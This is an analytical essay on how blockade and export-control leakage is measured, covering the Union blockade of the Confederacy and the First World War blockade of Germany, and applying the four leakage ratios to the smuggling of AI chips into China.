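# Historical blockade leakage rates and what they imply for enforcing limits on AI hardware

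## What a leakage rate measures

Oxford Public International Law defines a blockade roughly as a military operation in which a state at war stops all ships and aircraft, including neutral ones, from entering or leaving an enemy's ports, airports or coast. An embargo is a refusal to trade with a state in order to change its behaviour. The Guide to Humanitarian Law classes it as a sanction because it is not an act of war. An export control is a rule that bans the sale of listed goods to certain buyers or countries, or requires a licence for it. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips, which train and run AI models, out of China.

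No blockade, embargo or export control on record has stopped everything. The part that gets through is called leakage, and writers usually state it as a percentage. They disagree about what it is a percentage of, and the choice can change the rate tenfold or more.

### Four ratios for one flow

Suppose a country bought 1,000 machines a year from abroad until its suppliers imposed an export control. Smugglers now send it 50 machines a year, one per shipment, and 40 arrive. The world produces 2,000 machines a year, and the country's own factories make 80 of them.

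| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt success rate | shipments that arrive ÷ shipments attempted: 40 ÷ 50 | 80% |
| Volume leakage | what still arrives ÷ what was or would be traded without the control: 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4% |
| Diverted share | smuggled units ÷ everything the world produces of that good: 40 ÷ 2,000 | 2% |
| Dependence share | smuggled units ÷ all the target has of that good, from every source: 40 ÷ (40 + 80) | 33% |

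All four results are correct. A smuggler deciding whether to make another trip needs the 80%, while a government asking how much trade it has cut off needs the 4%. The manufacturer would hardly notice the missing 2% in its orders. The 33% matters most to an army that relies on the machines.

The ratios can also change separately. If smugglers increase their shipments to 500 machines and 400 arrive, the per-attempt success rate is still 80%, but volume leakage rises to 40% and the dependence share to 83%. If instead the same number of smuggled machines arrive as originally, but the country expands its own production from 80 machines to 360, the dependence share drops to 10%.

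Dividing the diverted share by the target's share of the world total gives the dependence share. In the example, the target gets 120 of the world's 2,000 machines, or 6%, and 2% divided by 6% is 33%. The same relation holds for AI chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, gives a median estimate that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 and roughly a third of China's. (Chips last for years, so the study compares accumulated stocks, while the example uses a single year's output.) The two shares are consistent because only about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in China since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

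Volume leakage depends on whether the trade that gets through is compared with past trade or with what trade would have been without the control. Past trade is easy to look up. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) uses it in a model of world trade where every forbidden link keeps a fraction of its earlier flow, 10% in the baseline, because "no sanction is watertight". (The paper uses "leakage" for a different quantity in the same model.) But past trade is a poor guide for a market that grows quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that pace, smuggling equal to 10% of a country's purchases three years ago would be less than 1% of what it might have bought today. It is better to compare smuggling with what the target would have bought without the control, but that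 amount can only be estimated, not observed.

It also matters who the seller is. China never joined the sanctions on Russia, so its exports of sanctioned goods to Russia are not necessarily evasion, as the Bank of Finland points out. These exports still weaken the sanctions, but they count only in a figure for everything that still arrives, not in a figure for smuggling.

### Shippers who never try

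The per-attempt success rate is the easiest of the four figures to get from smugglers' stories and capture records, but it is the most misleading because it counts only attempts. In the invented example, trade has fallen by 960 machines a year. Interception accounts for 10 of them, and nobody tried to ship the other 950. Volume leakage equals the per-attempt success rate multiplied by attempts as a share of the old trade, here 80% × 5% = 4%, and the drop in attempts accounts for nearly all of the reduction.

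The U.S. Coast Guard faced this problem with cocaine in the late 1990s and used two measures. Its seizure rate was the cocaine it seized as a percentage of the cocaine shipped by non-commercial sea routes. Its "smuggler success rate" was the cocaine that got in as a percentage of what smugglers would have shipped if the Coast Guard had not been there, so despite its name it was a form of volume leakage. The Coast Guard calculated that supply on these routes would begin to fall below demand at a seizure rate of 18.7% and a smuggler success rate of 38%. If both figures describe the same flow, then of every 100 tonnes that smugglers would like to ship, about 47 are shipped, of which 9 are seized and 38 arrive. The seizure rate doesn't count the more than 50 tonnes that are never shipped.

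Anthony, Crane and Hanson (2000), in *Deterrence Effects and Peru's Force-Down/Shoot-Down Policy*, found that operations against drug flights from Peru to Colombia between 1989 and 1995 seldom intercepted more than 2.5% of known flights, generally too few to deter pilots. In 1995, new rules let the Peruvian Air Force shoot down aircraft that ignored a signal to land. From March to November, interceptions averaged 13% and deterred another 64% of flights. In later years, an interception rate of only 7 to 12% kept air traffic below a tenth of its earlier level, even though around nine in ten of the remaining flights got through.

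This result may not carry over to other goods, for two reasons. The penalty was death, which few smugglers of machine tools or chips risk. Also, some of the cocaine may have gone another way, so the drop in flights can overstate how much the trade as a whole was deterred. In the United States, street purity fell by about 15% after the air route collapsed, a much smaller change than the drop in flights over Peru.

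The American Civil War has the same pattern. Most steamers that tried to run the Union blockade got through, yet shipping from Southern ports fell by more than 90%, according to figures from the historian Craig Symonds that Hall (2014) transcribes in *Did the Union Blockade of the South Really Work?*

### AI chips and how to count them

Training or running an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, most of which can happen at the same time. An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, can do many more calculations at once than an ordinary processor, which makes it far more effective for this work, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains.

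According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, five companies design the chips behind the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. They are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Manufacturing is even more concentrated, because the four American designers rely mainly on one company, TSMC in Taiwan, for their most advanced chips. A leading-edge plant costs many billions of dollars, takes years to reach an acceptable yield, and needs machines, sold only by the Dutch firm ASML, that print the finest circuit patterns. Few companies have the money to enter this business, and even fewer have the accumulated know-how to succeed in it.

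A handful of sellers publish accounts from which analysts can estimate world output of AI chips. In most of Epoch AI's estimates, the top of the range is about twice the bottom. World output, the denominator of the diverted share, is therefore known fairly well, but the number of smuggled chips is far less certain.

Chips differ greatly in computing power, so a plain count of them is a poor measure of total capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses capacity as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

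The leakage rate depends on whether it is measured in chips or in computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the largest American smuggling case so far involved about 80,000 chips. About half were B200s, which are newer and more powerful than Nvidia's H100s, and together the chips had the computing capacity of about 141,000 H100s. When smugglers favour the newest chips, smuggled chips make up a larger share of total computing capacity than of the total number of chips.

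The H100-equivalent is a figure from a specification sheet, but real performance also depends on memory and the links between chips. When Epoch AI tried to include these, it found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The unit's definition also varies. Another Epoch AI data set defines it by 16-bit performance, which gives a similar ratio for most chips.

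### Interception and detection

Interception means stopping a shipment before it arrives, and detection means learning that a shipment was illicit, possibly long after it arrived. A customs officer who opens the right crate does both. A prosecutor who obtains a trading company's emails only detects the shipments, but the emails may document every crate the company has ever sent.

For this reason, authorities can detect a much larger share of a flow than they intercept. If a smuggler sends 20 shipments, each with a 5% chance of attracting an investigator, the chance that all 20 escape notice is 0.95^20, or about 36%. There is therefore about a 64% chance that at least one leads to an investigation. An investigator who works back through the accounts can then expose earlier shipments that customs could not have stopped. Late detection improves the detection statistics and may close the route,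 but the buyer keeps the goods.

Epoch AI uses this reasoning when it assumes that about a quarter of chip diversion has been detected, a higher rate than for some other illicit trades. It bases this partly on research into tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33% is. The comparison is sensible but loose. The study's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. If 100 diverted chips were known, the true total would be 1,000 at a 10% detection rate and 125 at an 80% rate.

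### Where the figures come from

Capture records list only failed runs. To estimate the number of successful runs, a historian has to multiply the captures by some factor, which tends to come from wherever the records are good. The Union Navy reported 1,504 blockade runners captured or destroyed in the Civil War. HistoryNet multiplies that count by an average of 4.69 trips per vessel, based on 1863 data for just two ports, to estimate more than 7,000 successful runs. If the average were off by one trip, the total would change by about 1,500.

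Court cases provide names, dates and invoices, but they cover only the smugglers whom prosecutors found and thought they could convict, and they run years behind events. Their totals can also overstate how much hardware reached China. In the case with the 80,000 chips, American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a US server maker, sent $2.5 billion of hardware to a front company, which buys in its own name for a hidden buyer. In the indictment, they explicitly allege arrival in China for only $510 million of it. Epoch AI's list of such allegations omits failed attempts, so no one can use it to calculate a success rate per attempt.

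Press investigations share most of these faults, and they also find dealers more easily than companies that arrange their own imports. Reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can look for customers fairly openly. Harithas, in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, calls the specifics of the trade opaque and thinks evasion is probably more common than people suspect.

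Mirror statistics compare what one country records as exported with what its partner records as imported. A gap may point to smuggling. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) examines the extra goods that the EU and the UK exported to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic in 2022 and 2023, after sanctions on Russia began. About half of that extra trade never appeared in those countries' import records, probably because the goods went no further than Russia.

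But large gaps also arise without smuggling. American and Mexican figures for semiconductors sold from the United States to Mexico differed by about $10.2 billion in 2024, and the OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) attributes this gap to bookkeeping. The United States recorded many chips made in third countries as exports to Mexico, while Mexico recorded them as imports from the countries where they were made. The problem is worst at trading hubs such as Hong Kong, where re-exports are about 90% of all exports. Hubs also attract transshipment, the practice of sending goods through a third country that may lawfully receive them and then on to the forbidden buyer. The method is therefore least reliable where investigators most want to use it. Direct comparison is no longer possible for trade with Russia, which stopped publishing product-level data in 2022.

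The mark-up that a forbidden buyer pays over the open-market price indicates how hard a good is to get. In *From sanctions to price surges*, Korhonen and Simola (2025) take the steep rise in Russia's import prices as strong evidence that sanctions have limited its access. Price data can also show that the quantity traded fell even though its dollar value rose. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of Chinese ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, as Fortune (2025) reported from Bank of Finland research.

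The size of a mark-up depends heavily on the benchmark. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) follows 50 types of goods critical to Russia's war. In 2025 Russia paid Chinese sellers about 300% more than their other customers did. Its mark-up over world prices, across all suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war. Some of the Chinese premium predates the 2022 invasion and may reflect a preference for better equipment. A mark-up is good evidence of friction, but it cannot be used to calculate the quantity of goods that got through.

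Inspectors can count the chips at a company's sites. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but when Nvidia catalogued the hardware at its sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The count is strong evidence that about 50,000 chips were not at the sites Nvidia visited. It doesn't establish where they went, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

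The best evidence would come from the target's own archives, if they ever open. A purchasing ledger lists what arrived from every source, so historians can calculate the dependence share directly, without guessing how much smuggling went undetected. They may wait decades for such a ledger, and even then they have to allow for lost files and for procurement officials who had reason to exaggerate their successes to their superiors.

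## The Union blockade of the Confederacy, 1861 to 1865

President Abraham Lincoln proclaimed a blockade of the Southern coast on 19 April 1861, a week after Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter. The US Navy had 90 warships on paper but only three armed vessels ready for service on the Atlantic coast. The blockade had to cover 3,500 miles of shallow shoreline with 189 inlets, harbours and rivers, according to Browning's *The Union Blockade of the Southern States*.

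At first, large steamers crossed the Atlantic and ran straight into Southern ports. One of them, the *Fingal*, landed 9,620 rifle-muskets at Savannah in November 1861. The Confederates stopped risking big ships full of arms this way in January 1862, according to the American Society of Arms Collectors' *Small Arms Deliveries Through Wilmington* (2002). English-registered steamers then unloaded at Nassau, in the British Bahamas, and smaller vessels took the cargo on to the coast. Bermuda and Havana also became relay ports. Most of the danger in this transshipment lay in the last leg. A steamer could reach Wilmington, North Carolina, in about 48 hours from Nassau or 72 from Bermuda, and Mobile, Alabama, in two days from Havana.

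Charleston was the busiest Confederate port until early 1863, when Union ironclads moved into its main channel and Wilmington took its place. New Orleans fell in April 1862, Mobile Bay in August 1864 and Wilmington's main fort in January 1865. The navy learned that it could completely seal a port only by capturing it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the Gulf squadron.

### Counting the runs

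Confederate customs records are too sparse to show how much traffic got through, so historians have reconstructed it voyage by voyage. Marcus Price published lists of ships and their runs in the journal *The American Neptune* between 1948 and 1955, and many later statistics are based on them. Browning uses these lists to count nearly 3,000 attempts to run the blockade at Gulf ports, with an 83% success rate, and at least 2,054 attempts at ports in North and South Carolina. Wise (1989), in *Lifeline of the Confederacy*, dealt mainly with steamers and counted about 1,300 attempts, more than 1,000 of them successful. Jones, in *This Fraudulent Trade*, gives the same totals for a fleet of 300 steamers, of which 136 were captured and 85 destroyed. Those totals imply a success rate of at least 77% per attempt, close to the 80% that writers often quote.

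The first months of the war raise the Gulf figure considerably. In 1861, more than 400 vessels ran the Gulf blockade over 1,600 times, when the squadron's first commander had 11 ships to cover nearly 2,000 miles of coast. Those runs make up almost two-thirds of the roughly 2,500 successes during the war. Even if all roughly 500 failures came after 1861, the success rate in the later years would still have been about 64% (900 out of 1,400). Most of these vessels were small sailing craft, and Browning thinks their cargoes contributed little to the war effort.

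Historians disagree about whether the blockade became tighter. American Heritage's *The Blockade That Failed* reports Frank Owsley's estimates that the Union caught one runner in ten in 1861, one in eight in 1862, one in four in 1863 and one in three by late spring 1864. *The Union Blockade in the American Civil War* (Bonner and McCord, 2021) divides Price's and Wise's data into three-month periods and finds the opposite trend. The share of steamer attempts that ended in capture or destruction peaked at nearly 68% in July 1862 and fell below 13% by late 1864, when the blockading fleet was at its largest.

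Much of the disagreement between these estimates probably comes from mixing steam with sail. Bonner and McCord count only steamers, which improved quickly as British yards built fast, low, grey-painted ships for blockade running, while Owsley's estimates cover runners in general. A contributor to the forum thread *How successful was the US blockade?* draws the same distinction, citing Price's Gulf table, where steamers' success rate stayed fairly high to the end but sailing vessels' dropped sharply. It's also unclear whether Owsley's "one in three" refers to ships or to trips, and the two rates can differ a great deal.

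The 68% peak should be treated with caution. *Through the Blockade* (Lebergott 1981) cites a British consul who reported insurance rates of 7 to 15% that summer on European vessels and cargoes bound for the South. Insurers who expected to lose two ships in three would have charged far more. The peak may reflect a short run of bad luck, or the policies may have mainly covered the safer ocean leg.

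The figures for Mobile in Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Blockade Running in the Civil War* seem to contradict each other. The article puts the overall success rate in the last two years of the war below 25%, but it also reports that 19 of the 22 steamers (86%) that tried to reach Mobile in 1864 got in, and that the Union captured no steamer on its way out. The low figure therefore can't be a per-attempt success rate for steamers like these.

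Its origin is uncertain, but there are two likely explanations. It may reflect Mobile's early runners, which included many riverboats that officials had hired to start a trade with Cuba, according to a passage from Wise in Dead Confederates (2014). Union ships easily caught many of them, and the port's three most successful early steamers were all gone by mid-September 1863. Someone may also have counted surviving ships instead of successful trips. Only 79 of Wise's 300 steamers, or 26%, escaped capture and destruction.

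The success rate fell only when the ports were being captured. Owsley estimates that the Union was catching two out of three runners in January 1865. For steamers in the later years before that date, a success rate of 80% or slightly more is a fair summary.

### How long a blockade runner lasted

A ship with an 80% chance of getting through on each trip will probably not last long. If p is the chance of success on a one-way trip, the chance of at least one success before the ship is lost is p, of at least two is p², of at least three is p³, and so on. The expected number of successes is the sum p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1−p).

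| Success rate per one-way trip | Expected successful trips before loss | Chance of completing the first round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 81% |
| 80% | 4 | 64% |
| 67% | 2 | 44% |
| 50% | 1 | 25% |

A small change in the interception rate can greatly change how long a ship lasts. When the loss rate per trip rises from 10% to 20%, the success rate falls only from 90% to 80%, but the expected number of successful trips drops by more than half.

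The formula assumes that every trip carries the same risk and that owners keep sending a ship until they lose it. Some owners stopped before that happened, and good ships with good pilots faced less risk than others. The formula still fits the record quite well. Wise's 300 steamers made about 3.3 successful trips each, and Jones puts the average lifetime at four runs. According to R. Thomas Campbell, one Liverpool firm with nine steamers completed 49 of 58 attempts, or 5.4 successes per ship.

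This is why Symonds could say, in the interview that Hall transcribes, that about three-quarters of attempts succeeded and that about three-quarters of the ships were eventually captured or destroyed. (The transcript gives the losses as 282 of 301 ships, which would be 94%. Jones's 221 of 300 fits the claim better.)

Whether such losses drive owners out of business depends on how soon a ship pays for itself. Browning writes that a single round trip could cover the cost of the ship and its cargo. If owners needed two successful one-way trips on average, they would break even at a success rate of 67%. According to HistoryNet, runners generally needed at least three trips, which raises the break-even rate to 75%. By these estimates, the trade would have become unprofitable once Union ships stopped between a quarter and a third of attempts. In late 1864 they were stopping fewer than 13% of steamers.

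When a blockade runner was captured, its owners lost the ship and cargo, but British sailors who had not resisted were released and could sign on again. American Heritage puts a captain's pay at £1,000 for a voyage that often took no more than a week.

Lebergott thought smuggling cotton was much less profitable than the memoirs claimed. As evidence, he estimated from Price's lists that fewer than 10% of runners had made more than one trip, which he explained by the high risk of capture. In calculating an investor's return, he used a 47.4% probability that capture would wipe out the investment. This figure is not the share of trips that the Union stopped. If success doubled the investor's money, the expected gain at those odds would be only about 5%.

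If 47.4% were the loss rate for one-way trips, a ship would average 1.1 successful trips before being lost, a third of what Wise's steamers achieved. If it were the loss rate for round trips, about 27% of ships would be lost on each leg, which is much closer to the record.

Hetherington and Kower (2009) reexamined the same data in *A Reexamination of Lebergott's Paradox About Blockade Running* and reported "startlingly different results". A rough check supports their results. If only 40 of the 400 vessels in the Gulf in 1861 had made more than one run, each of those 40 would have had to make about 31 runs before the end of the year.

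In *Technological diffusion and the Union blockade* (2011), Hetherington and Kower correct an error in Lebergott's work and find a 700% return on the famous steamer *Banshee* quite plausible. They also calculate that investors in the Bee Company, a leading blockade-running firm, earned more than 86%, over twice the profit reported in earlier work. Purpose-built steamers, which were significantly harder to catch, spread faster than any innovation on record from the late 19th or early 20th century. The puzzle of the missing second trips was largely a mistake, and high profits coexisted with frequent losses.

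### How much cotton got out

Cotton was the Confederacy's main export. Steamers took out about 159,000 bales in 1864, their best year, and about 113,000 of these left from Wilmington. Sailing vessels added roughly 13,000.

Converting this to volume leakage requires a figure for pre-war trade. The economic historian David Surdam, in *Between the Lines Trading*, estimates that European and Northern buyers obtained 1.5 to 2.0 million bales during the war, and puts the wartime volume at one-ninth of the 1860 level. Spread over four years, those figures imply pre-war sales of roughly 3.4 to 4.5 million bales a year. Measured against a round figure of 4 million, volume leakage by steamer was about 4% in 1864.

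The result was similar at Mobile. The port exported 456,421 bales of cotton in the year to August 1861. Encyclopedia of Alabama reports that only 32,000 to 35,000 bales got out to Havana from February 1862 to August 1864, about 3% of the earlier annual rate. Yet nearly nine in ten of the steamers that tried to reach Mobile in 1864 succeeded.

The gap exists because few ships sailed and those that did were built for speed. Campbell counts 244 safe arrivals in Confederate ports in 1864. If about as many steamers left, each carried roughly 650 bales, and moving a normal year's cotton would have taken more than 6,000 such departures.

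But the blockade was only one of the things holding cotton back. In 1861 Southerners kept their crop off the market, hoping that a shortage would force Britain to recognise the Confederacy. The timing was poor because Britain was well stocked after a bumper crop. It held 1.1 million bales in June 1861, about 450,000 above normal, according to American Heritage. Southerners also burned cotton to keep it out of Union hands, and a British consul estimated that they had destroyed about a million bales by the summer of 1862.

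The embargo weakens Symonds's preferred statistic, that shipping fell by more than 90% between the twelve months before Fort Sumter and the twelve months after. A contributor to *How successful was the US blockade?* quotes the historian Burton Hendrick, who argued that foreign ships stayed away in the winter of 1861–62 because there was no cotton to collect. This is a good objection to the figures for 1861 and early 1862, but it doesn't apply to 1864, when the Confederate government was desperate to export. Under a policy it introduced in late 1863, the government claimed a third and later half of the cargo space on blockade runners for cotton and military supplies.

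Prices also suggest that the blockade was the main obstacle to cotton exports. Before the war, a pound of cotton cost one or two cents more in New York than in Southern ports. Surdam finds that by the middle of the war the gap was 20 cents or more, adjusted for inflation. Real prices tripled and quadrupled in New York and Liverpool but stagnated in Southern ports. If the South had run short of cotton or refused to sell it, prices there should have risen too. Plenty of cotton was available, but getting it out was expensive.

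Lebergott estimates that smugglers took 608,000 bales of Confederate cotton overland to the Union, although an earlier estimate was 400,000. Lebergott's estimate is higher than the total of about 450,000 bales that steamers and sailing vessels carried through the blockade between 1862 and 1865. About 70,000 more bales left through Mexico by way of the Rio Grande, where Union ships could not interfere with vessels on the Mexican side.

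Much of the Northern trade was legal. Lincoln's administration licensed traders to buy cotton behind Confederate lines, because New England's textile mills needed it and Lincoln needed votes in Massachusetts and New York. About 300,000 bales passed through New Orleans after the Union captured it, though some of these may also be counted in the overland total. In return, the South received food and manufactured goods. The Union general in command at Memphis complained that since its capture the city had been worth more to the Confederacy than Nassau. Surdam suspects this was exaggerated, but reports that Union officers sometimes traded three pounds of meat for a pound of cotton, far better terms than the Confederate government could get by running the blockade.

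Volume leakage was therefore about 4% for steamers in their best year and about 11% for cotton by all routes combined. The Union government's own permits account for part of the difference.

### Whether the blockade worked

Owsley and others call the blockade a failure because the Confederate armies got their weapons. Still (1983) titled an article *A Naval Sieve*. According to American Heritage, 600,000 small arms came through the blockade, 330,000 of them through Gulf ports. About 62 cargoes the size of the *Fingal*'s could have carried all 600,000. The South depended heavily on these imports because it had little heavy industry and had seized too few weapons from federal arsenals to supply its armies. Near the end of the war, General Robert E. Lee warned that if Fort Fisher, which guarded Wilmington, fell, Richmond would have to be evacuated. Historians on both sides of the dispute generally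 accept that the Confederacy never lost a major battle for lack of arms or ammunition.

Rifles are a favourable case for smugglers because a small ship can carry thousands of them and an army can use them for years. *Northern Naval Superiority and the Economics of the American Civil War* (Surdam, 2001) instead examines the South's losses. Export revenue fell steeply. Even at the New York price, which had roughly quadrupled, one-ninth of the old volume would have brought in less than half of the old revenue, and Southerners didn't receive that price. Arms also became more expensive because buyers paid for the extra shipping and for the cargoes that never arrived.

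The two camps draw opposite conclusions from the breakdown of the South's railways. American Heritage blames the South's severe shortages on that breakdown and on Union armies, rather than on the blockade. Surdam argues that the blockade helped cause the breakdown. The South grew enough food, but its troops were concentrated in Virginia and Tennessee, and coastal shipping would have been the cheapest way to carry bulky grain and meat to them. With the sea route closed, this freight moved to railways built mainly to carry cotton from the interior to the ports. If Surdam is right, much of the blockade's damage came from the loss of voyages between Southern ports, which a count of steamers arriving from Nassau does not measure.

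Symonds similarly argues that the armies had what they needed to fight, but that shortages and inflation wore down the families at home, who wrote letters begging soldiers to desert. Symonds doesn't think anyone can measure this effect. It is also hard to separate from the effects of the Confederacy's reckless printing of money and the absence of so many men from their farms.

Bonner and McCord doubt that the blockade deterred anyone who wanted to challenge it. They point out that the number of steamers running it rose every year from 1861 to 1864, and they call the case for deterrence "speculative". A reviewer of their book objects that they looked mainly at people who had chosen a high-risk, high-reward trade. The objection is sound, because the merchants whom a blockade would deter were those in ordinary bulk trade, which Bonner and McCord accept stopped almost at once. They also agree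 that the blockade contributed substantially to the Union victory, despite its poor record against steamers.

Surdam goes further and suggests that the blockade alone might eventually have broken the Confederacy. Hummel (2004), in *Review of Northern Naval Superiority*, accepts much of the economic analysis but not this conclusion. He objects that Surdam credits the blockade with the effects of joint army and navy operations that the Union would have mounted anyway, including the capture of New Orleans, which damaged Southern trade more than any other single blow. It is also unclear whether even ideal cotton sales could have bought enough iron both to maintain the railways and to build a navy to rival the Union's. Hummel suggests testing Surdam's conclusion by comparing the Confederacy with countries that survived a similar disadvantage at sea, such as the United States in the Revolution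 and the War of 1812.

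## The blockades of Germany in the two world wars

The main leak in the Allied blockade of Germany from 1914 to 1918 was lawful trade through nearby neutral countries. The Netherlands, Denmark and Switzerland bordered Germany, and Sweden and Norway were a short voyage away, whereas the Confederacy's only neutral neighbour was Mexico, at the far end of its territory. In the Second World War, German forces held the coast from Norway to the Spanish border, but the rubber and tin that German industry wanted were in Japanese-held Asia. After June 1941, these materials could reach Germany only by sea, halfway round the world.

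### Trade through the neutrals

Mines, submarines and coastal guns had made it too dangerous to patrol close to German harbours, so the British and French navies closed the exits from the North Sea instead. According to Kramer's *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (2020), Germany's merchant fleet disappeared from the oceans within a week. Of its roughly 1,500 ships, the Allies captured 245, another 1,059 were stuck in neutral ports, and 221 could sail only in the Baltic.

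Neutral ships could still supply Germany's neighbours, and at first the Allies let many goods through. They broadly followed the 1909 London Declaration, which the main naval powers had signed but never ratified. It allowed warships to seize arms bound for a neutral port if there was good reason to think they would go on to the enemy. Food and fuel were contraband only if they were meant for enemy forces. Cotton, ores and fertiliser passed freely.

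The result was transshipment on a large scale, the same practice that has brought AI servers to China through Southeast Asia. In roughly the first year of the war, New York's exports to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million, while its exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million. The fall of about $85 million almost equals the rise of about $84 million. Some of the extra cargo probably stayed in Scandinavia, replacing goods that the countries at war no longer supplied. British merchants also supplied the same route. In the first six months of the war, the northern neutrals' share of British exports doubled and their share of British re-exports tripled, according to *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (Broadberry and Vonyó, 2025).

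Broadberry and Vonyó reproduce figures from the economic historians Lance Davis and Stanley Engerman on how much of the neutrals' own exports went to Germany.

| Country | Share of exports going to Germany, average 1911–13 | Wartime peak | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 29.5% | 58.7% (1916) | 43.4% |
| Norway | 17.0% | 29.6% (1916) | 11.3% |
| Sweden | 21.5% | 36.9% (1915) | 21.7% |
| Netherlands | 49.2% | 44.9% (1914) | 39.9% |

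Broadberry and Vonyó take the Dutch figures as a sign that the blockade restrained Dutch exports from the start, but this is doubtful for food. Before the war, much of the Dutch trade with Germany consisted of overseas goods in transit up the Rhine. As that transit trade shrank, Dutch farmers could sell much more to Germany without raising the overall share. Kramer reports that in the first half of 1916 Germany received 5 million gold marks' worth of food a day from the Netherlands, perhaps 28.5% of all German imports by value. (The percentage is a year's sales at that rate divided by 1916 imports of 6.4 billion marks. The share for the whole year was lower because sales slackened in the autumn.) The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to a secret meeting of politicians that without such imports from the neutrals Germany would have lost the war in early 1916.

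Almost none of this food had passed through the blockade. Lord Robert Cecil, the British minister responsible for the blockade, told the House of Commons that apart from coffee and a little butter, none of these Dutch goods had ever come under the Navy's control (Hansard, 1917). The Dutch sold Germany what they grew themselves and ate imported food instead.

### From searching ships to rationing countries

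The first remedy was to search ships. A squadron that grew from eight vessels to forty patrolled the waters between Scotland, Norway and Iceland and sent suspicious ships into port. Customs officers telegraphed the details of each cargo to London, where a committee could release the ship, remove part of the cargo or send the case to a prize court. The committee drew on informants in ports, banks and insurance offices, and on copies of ships' manifests. It could often find out who had bought a crate but could not control what the buyer did with it.

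Trade associations were meant to keep neutral countries' imports from reaching Germany. The Dutch government could not promise this, because Germany would have treated the promise as a breach of neutrality, but private shipowners and bankers could, according to 1914-1918-Online, an encyclopedia of the war. They ran the Netherlands Overseas Trust, which gained a monopoly of the country's overseas trade and shipping and guaranteed to the Allies that goods consigned to it would stay in the Netherlands. Some goods still passed through to Germany, which gave it a reason to keep respecting Dutch neutrality. The United States, then still neutral, protested that such "consignment corporations" had the power to refuse American goods, according to a diplomatic note reprinted in *Nelson's history of the war*.

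A guarantee was only as reliable as the guarantor's knowledge of its customers, so at a conference in Paris in June 1915 the French proposed limiting each neutral country's imports to their pre-war level. The Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden then agreed to import no more than pre-war quantities of essential goods. Under these quotas, the Allies no longer had to trace each shipment. They estimated each country's normal consumption and treated anything above that as intended for Germany.

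Quotas had a weakness, which an invented example can show. Suppose a neutral country produces 100 tons of butter a year, imports 50, eats 100 and exports 50, half to Germany and half to Britain. A quota of 50 tons prevents it from becoming a warehouse for Germany. But it can still send Germany the 25 tons that used to go to Britain, and if its people eat 10 tons less, Germany can have those too. Germany now gets 60 tons instead of 25, with no breach of the quota. In general:

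exports to Germany = home production + imports − home consumption − exports elsewhere

The quota limits only imports. Denmark's figures are consistent with this, since the share of its exports going to Germany doubled between 1911–13 and 1916.

To close this gap, the Allies had to deal with the neutrals' own produce, and one method was to buy it. According to *The British Blockade During World War I*, an article in a student journal, a British memorandum of January 1917 reported that Britain had bought all but 15% of Norway's fish catch to keep it out of German markets. The Allies also bargained for limits on exports to Germany, which the British had persuaded the Dutch to accept by the autumn of 1916.

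The United States entered the war in April 1917 and adopted the controls it had protested against. It blacklisted companies that broke the rules, restricted the coal that ships needed for fuel, and helped ration neutral countries' imports, many of which came from America. From July 1917 it imposed an almost total embargo on trade with the Netherlands.

| Buyer | US exports, year to June 1916 | US exports, year to June 1918 | Change |
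|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | $97.5m | $6.4m | −93% |
| Denmark | $55.9m | $5.0m | −91% |
| Norway | $53.6m | $25.2m | −53% |
| Sweden | $52.0m | $4.1m | −92% |
| Switzerland | $8.0m | $21.2m | +165% |

Switzerland was an exception because the French thought its economy was important to the Allies. Dutch food exports to Germany fell to nothing in 1918. Germany still took 40% of Dutch exports that year, but the total had collapsed. The encyclopedia gives Dutch export ratios, apparently exports relative to national income, of 0.59 in 1913 and 0.10 in 1918. Multiplying these by Germany's share of Dutch exports in each year implies that sales to Germany fell by about 86% relative to the Dutch economy.

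### How much Germany still imported

Broadberry and Vonyó reproduce estimates of German imports at constant 1913 prices, in which imports did not fall with every tightening of the rules.

| Period | Main Allied measures | German imports, billion marks a year | Share of 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | none | 10.8 | 100% |
| August–December 1914 | contraband lists | 5.0 (annual rate) | 47% |
| 1915 | ban on all German trade from March, first quotas | 5.9 | 55% |
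| 1916 | more quotas, limits on Dutch exports from autumn | 6.4 | 59% |
| 1917 | American controls | 4.2 | 39% |
| 1918 | joint American and British rationing | 4.2 | 39% |

Volume leakage rose for two years while the Allies tightened their rules. The outbreak of war had cut off trade abruptly, but merchants then found routes through neutral countries faster than the Allies could close them. Volume leakage did not fall sharply until 1917.

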